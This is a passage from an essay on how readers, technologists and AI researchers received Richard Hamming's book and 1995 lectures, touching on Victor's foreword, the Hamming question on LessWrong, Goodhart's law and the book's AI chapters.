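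That conclusion does not follow from one success. To know whether Hamming's habits made the difference, one would need to hear from people who had the same habits and did not succeed. One of Hackaday's readers asked for this, complaining of successful old men who tell a captive audience "If I could do this, so can you". Victor himself weakens the case by crediting Bell Labs' output to its concentration of talent and money and, above all, to the sense of public duty that came with being a regulated monopoly. Readers cannot acquire these features of an institution by practice.

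Victor's third claim is that great achievements in Hamming's world were "gifts of knowledge to humanity". He points to Hamming's recurring examples, including information theory, relativity, high-level programming languages and the fast Fourier transform (a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies). People use these by learning them, and they are free to anyone who makes the effort. Victor notes that Hamming wrote books, but he suggests that today the inventor of error-correcting codes would feel pushed to found "error-correcting.com" and sell encoding as a service. The idea would stay hidden behind an API, an interface that lets customers' programs use a service without revealing how it works, and the founder would wait for a large company to buy the business.

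Stripe sells APIs that other businesses use to take payments. To its credit, it printed Victor's foreword, which criticizes this way of doing business. The criticism only partly applies to Stripe, because Victor objects to withholding a discovery that others could learn, and a payments company mostly sells the work of moving money. Stripe's page for the book repeats his language about surpassing the great minds of the past but leaves out his point that great work is a gift to the public.

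Victor's contrast between the two periods is too sharp. Bell Labs did seek ownership of Hamming's codes, and he and his colleague Bernard Holbrook received a US patent on an error-correcting system in 1951. The patent published the method, so anyone could learn it, but not everyone was free to use it. Victor also treats public service and open knowledge as nearly the same thing. He quotes Hamming's remark that the Navy wanted its money back from the students, and comments that it did not want it back "with an IPO" (a sale of shares to the public). That is true, but military research is often secret, as Hamming's own calculations at Los Alamos were, even though they were public service.

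Victor does not discuss AI in the foreword, although the book has three chapters on it. Readers of the Stripe edition therefore get no guide to what has happened in AI since Hamming's examples from the 1950s and 1960s.

### Important problems and lone discoverers

Nielsen objected to Hamming's picture of success on different grounds. Hamming used to ask colleagues at lunch what the important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. Nielsen thought this "kind of a silly framing" because it takes the accepted definition of the field for granted. His counterexample was Alan Turing, who was working on a fairly esoteric question in logic posed by the mathematician David Hilbert. The most important idea in the resulting paper was the universal computer, which nobody could have listed as an important problem because nobody had yet thought of it. Nielsen would rather look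 for a subject that few others have noticed than compete with a thousand people on the same one.

Star Simpson, an engineer and founder who also took part, replied that Hamming's own work had not come from winning a race to answer a set question, and Nielsen agreed. Nielsen objects to Hamming's advice, not to Hamming's career. Victor's account of that career supports Nielsen, since the codes grew out of practical problems that nobody had listed as great ones.

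The group also discussed Hamming's habit of measuring his output in "micro-Nobels", small but original insights. Matuschak wondered whether counting these steers people towards solving problems and away from finding them. Nielsen pointed out that adding up to one Nobel Prize over a 100-year life would take a micro-Nobel about every 50 minutes. Over a 40-year career of 2,000 working hours a year, it would take one about every five minutes. Hamming almost certainly did not mean the unit literally, but the calculation shows that important work does not come from adding up small results at a steady rate.

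Zuegel had a more general doubt about learning from the lives of great scientists, which was that biographies tend to be "just so" stories, tidied up afterwards, and it is hard to tell from them what mattered. Simpson added that when eminent people say "we invented", the "we" may cover a few hundred others. Hamming's willingness to describe his mistakes is a partial answer. Tukey twice suggested the idea behind the fast Fourier transform to him. The first time, Hamming's machine could not do it in practice. By the second time he had a better machine, but he remembered only that the idea was bad, not why. Wagen quotes the lesson Hamming drew, which was to remember the reason whenever you decide something cannot be done. Hamming would have left this story out if he had only wanted to look good, but he still chose which failures to tell.

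Nielsen recommended watching people at work instead, and mentioned the snooker champion Ronnie O'Sullivan, who says he learned largely by imitating videos of an earlier champion, Stephen Hendry. The 1995 recordings only partly offer this, since they show Hamming thinking aloud in front of a class but mostly telling stories about research he did decades earlier.

Wagen's main objection was that the book is a guide for individuals. Hamming says a lot about how to succeed in imperfect organizations but much less about what a better one would look like, so anyone hoping to reform science may be disappointed. Victor doesn't really answer this objection in his foreword. He regrets that universities now push their researchers towards start-ups, but ends by endorsing Hamming's view that bad conditions are no excuse for bad work.

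Wagen recommended the book all the same, as a modern kind of "wisdom literature" like the biblical Proverbs, which are of little use to people who only read through them. He inferred from this that the limit on technical progress is wisdom, which anyone can acquire, rather than any specific technical skill. That conclusion does not follow from the kind of book Hamming wrote. Wagen's comparison also makes the book very hard to criticize, because a reader who gets nothing from it may not have struggled with it enough. Hamming had objected to the same kind of excuse from believers in thinking machines.

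## How technologists and AI researchers received the AI lectures

AI researchers often recommend Hamming, but nearly always for "You and Your Research". They seem to have written almost nothing about his three lectures on whether machines can think. The fullest responses to these lectures come from programmers who read the matching chapters of the book and posted notes on their own websites.

Pete Millspaugh's *Things I found interesting in Richard Hamming's The Art of Doing Science* (2023) covers topics from napkin arithmetic to dictionaries but omits the book's three AI chapters. Imad Dabbura, who summarized the book in May 2026, introduced it as a playbook for working in a field that will change fundamentally several times during a career.

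### Two readers of the AI chapters

*Dave's book review for The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* contains notes on every chapter, written in 2025 and early 2026 for an informal book club with Shae Erisson and Brit Butler. Dave, a programmer with more than 25 years of experience, groaned on reaching the AI chapters because he was sick of the subject. But when Hamming asked which of life's burdens machines could lift, Dave wrote "Yessss!!!!" He was less pleased by Hamming's remark that famous experts, especially in medicine, do little better than beginners, and responded, "Now do the study on engineers and mathematicians!"

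Hamming wrote that he could make a machine print "I have a soul" and nobody would be impressed. Dave wished he could bring Hamming to 2025, "when people are very impressed indeed by such statements". The sentence is still poor evidence that a machine has a soul. A language model can produce it without a programmer typing it in, but the model learned from text by people who say such things about themselves.

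Hamming complained that people who judge thinking by results could go on believing that machines don't think, simply because machines had not yet produced the results. Dave also replied that the same standard now lets people believe that machines do think, because machines produce the appearance of the results. He is right about this change, but a working program or a valid proof is an actual result, whatever produced it. The doubtful step is inferring thinking from the result, and Hamming doubted it too.

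Hamming had wondered whether thinking might be "an artifact of largeness", something that appears when enough unthinking parts come together, as friction does. Dave replied with a correspondent's argument that a fractal looks the same at every size, and that if language models are like that, nobody will get intelligence by making them bigger. The argument depends on this comparison, but Dave gives no evidence for it. Larger models have repeatedly managed tasks that smaller ones could not, which doesn't prove that they think but is not what he would expect.

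Dave's main disagreement with Hamming was about power. Hamming had asked who is to blame when a medical program makes a mistake. Dave thought the next question was whether the answer changes if the organization using the program cares only about short-term profit and would gladly shift the blame. Hamming had also expected machines to take the routine jobs and leave people the more humane ones, but Dave pointed out that machines had moved into creative work first. By chapter 8 he had concluded that the machines are just tools, and that the problem is who owns them and how the owners use them.

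Dave calls himself an "AI" hater, and admits that five or ten years earlier he would have cheered these chapters. The chapter on experts made him worry that he had become one of the people Hamming describes, who cling to old methods and hold up everyone else. He decided to carry on as he was, and added that Hamming's opinion of him, either way, "wouldn't prove anything". Of the readers discussed here, Dave comes closest to doing the exercise Hamming set his class, which was to argue against yourself.

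*Real AI*, an undated page on the secretGeek wiki, credits Hamming with a much firmer conclusion: that we will never build a "genuine" AI. On this reading the machines are good enough, but human egos will not accept any of them as intelligent, so people throw out each test as soon as a machine passes it. The example is the Turing test. The page's author remembers reading Hamming in early 2015, shortly before newspapers reported that a program called Eugene had passed, and a month later somebody declared the test almost worthless. (Those reports actually date from June 2014. The author also places Hamming's opinions in the 1980s or earlier, although he was still turning the subject over the night before he lectured on it in 1995.)

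Some of this does come from Hamming, who blamed ego and noticed that people call a task rote once a program can do it. But he offered this as a reason to distrust one's own judgment, and he didn't go as far as "never". His slides for the class debate give the goal as "to think about this question, not to give answers". They also include two warnings, that wanting machines to think doesn't mean that they can, and that wanting them not to doesn't mean that they can't. The wiki's author kept only the second. The slides may not be in Hamming's own words, but the archive's summary of the session, in which he tells listeners to come to their own evaluation, supports them. A sentence that Dave copied out of chapter 7, "We simply do not know what we are talking about", does too.

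The prediction itself has also held up poorly. If ego always kept people from crediting machines, Dave would have no reason to complain that people believe machines too readily. People can also have good reasons to drop a test. Eugene posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd answers, so a judge could decide the test was too easy without acting out of wounded pride.

### The question about important problems

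Hamming's lunch-table question, about the most important problems in a person's field, has a much larger following. It comes up regularly on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where many people who work on AI safety write. The site's index, *Hamming Questions*, lists its reference post, *The Hamming Question*, as a February 2019 post by the user Raemon. Ravid (2020), in *Hamming Questions*, posted the same definition on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

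The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, had meanwhile applied the question to people's personal lives, asking what the most important problems in their lives were and what was stopping them from working on them. Raemon's post includes an account by the AI safety researcher Vika Krakovna of a weekend that twelve CFAR alumni spent on these questions. They asked her what would have stopped her if, five years later, she had made no major impact on the world. On the last day, anyone who wanted feedback sat in the middle while the others guessed at that person's biggest bottlenecks. Krakovna found the guesses surprisingly accurate, even those from people who hardly knew her.

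A commenter thought this stretched the question too far. The commenter argued that a trained scientist can work on almost any problem in the field and leave the others for later, but in most other parts of life somebody has to do the less important things too. Raemon largely agreed and wanted to reserve the original question for research. Raemon also guessed that between 10 and 50 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, were asking it about their own research. Raemon based this guess on a few people saying so and on inferences from what others wrote.

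Hamming's rule that a problem is important only if somebody has "a reasonable attack" on it is awkward for AI safety researchers. One commenter on Raemon's post observed that nobody had a reasonable attack on AI alignment, and that people worked on it anyway because the consequences were so great. If they had followed the rule literally, they would have worked on something else. People who work on alignment generally believe it has to be solved by a deadline, and the rule is bad advice for such problems, though it makes sense for ones that can wait, such as anti-gravity.

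John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried to make Hamming's question more useful in *Research Hamming Questions*, which he posted in March 2022. He told readers to set a timer for at least two minutes and write down their field's most important problems. He then offered other ways to find them, such as asking what the field needs to measure but cannot, or which concept seems central although nobody has clearly defined it. He named one prompt after pica, a condition in which people who lack iron may crave ice, and asked where researchers pursue things that only seem to help with the main problem.

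One reader, who was finishing a PhD, answered the whole list for AI alignment. The barriers they named began with "We don't know what agents are" and included not knowing what alignment means. Under concepts that still lacked a proper formulation, the reader wrote "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) three times in a row. The reader also wrote off their own work on penalizing an AI for its side effects, because the best version worked in a range of situations but broke down under heavy optimization. This is an unusually frank use of Hamming's question, but the reader had nearly finished with that work already, so the exercise may have recorded a change of mind rather than caused one. The reader also got stuck where Hamming had in his AI lectures, on words that nobody could define.

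Others argued in the comments over whether such work was a "reasonable attack". One replied that Hamming's scheme doesn't quite fit a field that hasn't yet settled on its basic ideas. In such a field, a researcher might try something that would be easy for anyone who understood what was going on, and learn from the failure.

AI researchers outside the safety community use the talk as career advice. Schulman (2020) recommends it at the start of *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, which he wrote in 2017 for fellows at OpenAI. Schulman thinks clever, hard-working people fail to do great research mainly because they work on unimportant problems. He advises the fellows to ask whether a project could bring a 10 per cent improvement or a tenfold one, and to choose a goal before choosing a method. His own goal as a student was to get a simulated 3D robot to learn to run. DeepMind's success with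 Atari games led many others to adopt a method called Q-learning, but he had already decided that it didn't suit his robot. He stayed with policy gradients, which directly adjust a program's behavior to earn more reward, and this led to PPO, one of his best-known algorithms. The story supports Hamming's advice to have a goal, and it supports Nielsen's preference for uncrowded problems at least as strongly.

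The AI researcher Jason Wei draws a different lesson from the same talk in *Practicing AI research*, quoting Hamming's advice to give at least half of one's time to presentation. Wei uses it to support his own view that publicizing work is the most underrated research skill. He also admits that he once aimed simply to get as many papers as possible into conferences, which led to some of his incremental work in 2021. He doesn't mention that Hamming gave a whole lecture on that mistake.

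### "You Get What You Measure"

In *You Get What You Measure*, his lecture of 1 June, Hamming (1995) argued that the way people choose to measure things largely controls what happens. He retold the physicist Arthur Eddington's story of fishermen who concluded from their catch that the fish in the sea had a minimum size, when the holes in their net had set that minimum. The book's chapter adds cases in which the measure also changes behavior. If a manager judges programmers by lines of code, they will write more lines. Dave compared this to rating restaurants by how fast they can shovel food into a bucket. Courses that weed out students who are weak at early mathematics may lose some who would have been good at the later abstract reasoning.

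This lecture bears on AI at least as directly as the three on thinking machines, since developers train a model by rewarding whatever raises a score. But AI researchers who write about badly chosen objectives usually credit the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea to Goodhart's 1975 observation that monetary measures broke down once central banks adopted them as targets, and argues that deep learning by definition makes a measure the target. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) also cites Goodhart, along with the social scientist Donald Campbell and a more recent analysis by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

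*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) puts the problem in symbols. Call the real goal $G$, the measure $M$, and the discrepancy between them

$$\xi = M - G.$$

Picking the candidate with the highest $M$ favors both a high $G$ and a high $\xi$. If the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate that scores ten points above average on the measure will, on average, be only five points above average on the goal. The other five points are error.

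The neglect of Hamming is hard to call unfair. Goodhart stated his law twenty years earlier, and the story of the net makes a different point from Goodhart's, since the fishermen are not trying to catch big fish and nothing they do changes what lives in the sea. A saved copy of the YouTube page for Hamming's career talk shows 2,750 views for the lecture, less than half as many as for the first AI lecture.

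### The 1995 arguments today

Hamming's best example of machine originality was the triangle proof, which Minsky probably worked out by hand. A machine's proof of something nobody had proved before is a stronger example, because nobody could have put that proof into the machine. Anyone who agrees with the first student in the class debate that a computer is not capable of creative thought must explain why such a proof doesn't count. Hamming's distinctions allow such an explanation. In his terms, even a new theorem has only psychological novelty, and he suspected that thinking lies in how a thing is done, whereas a proof checker would accept the same proof from anyone or anything. A later student said that the real test was what a computer could learn and do on its own, and by that test the amount of human guidance also matters.

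The slides' list of common remarks begins with this one: "I would never have my life depend on a machine!" *Real AI* answers that people do so whenever they cross a bridge, fly or receive a pacemaker. But a bridge makes no decisions about the person crossing it, so the pacemaker is a closer match for the remark. It senses the heartbeat and can withhold its pulse when the heart doesn't need one.

Hamming expected a doctor to stand between the patient and the medical program for a long time. How soon the doctor can safely step back depends partly on how many cases the program has handled without a serious error. Even if physicians find none in 500 cases, the true error rate could still be about 0.6 per cent, since a program with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a record ($0.994^{500} \approx 0.05$). Judging the program this way doesn't require deciding whether it thinks,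 and a printed table with the same record would deserve the same trust.

The last student in the debate asked what would stop a computer from learning to write its own programs. Nothing did, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Hamming had forecast that by 2020 experts in a field would generally write their own programs instead of leaving the work to programmers. Millspaugh thought in 2023 that this was still pretty far off, but such an expert can now describe the problem in plain words and have an AI write the program. The laboratories usually report AI's share of the code, which is close to counting lines, and Hamming had warned against judging programmers that way. That share also doesn't show who decides what is worth writing.

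The student also asked whether such a computer might evolve much faster than humans did. The share of code that a computer writes doesn't show this, because a program can write a great deal of code without producing a better program. Evolving quickly also wouldn't show whether the computer thinks. By the reasoning of the student who had traced thinking to questions and questions to needs, a computer that writes its own programs would still have to need something from them in order to think.
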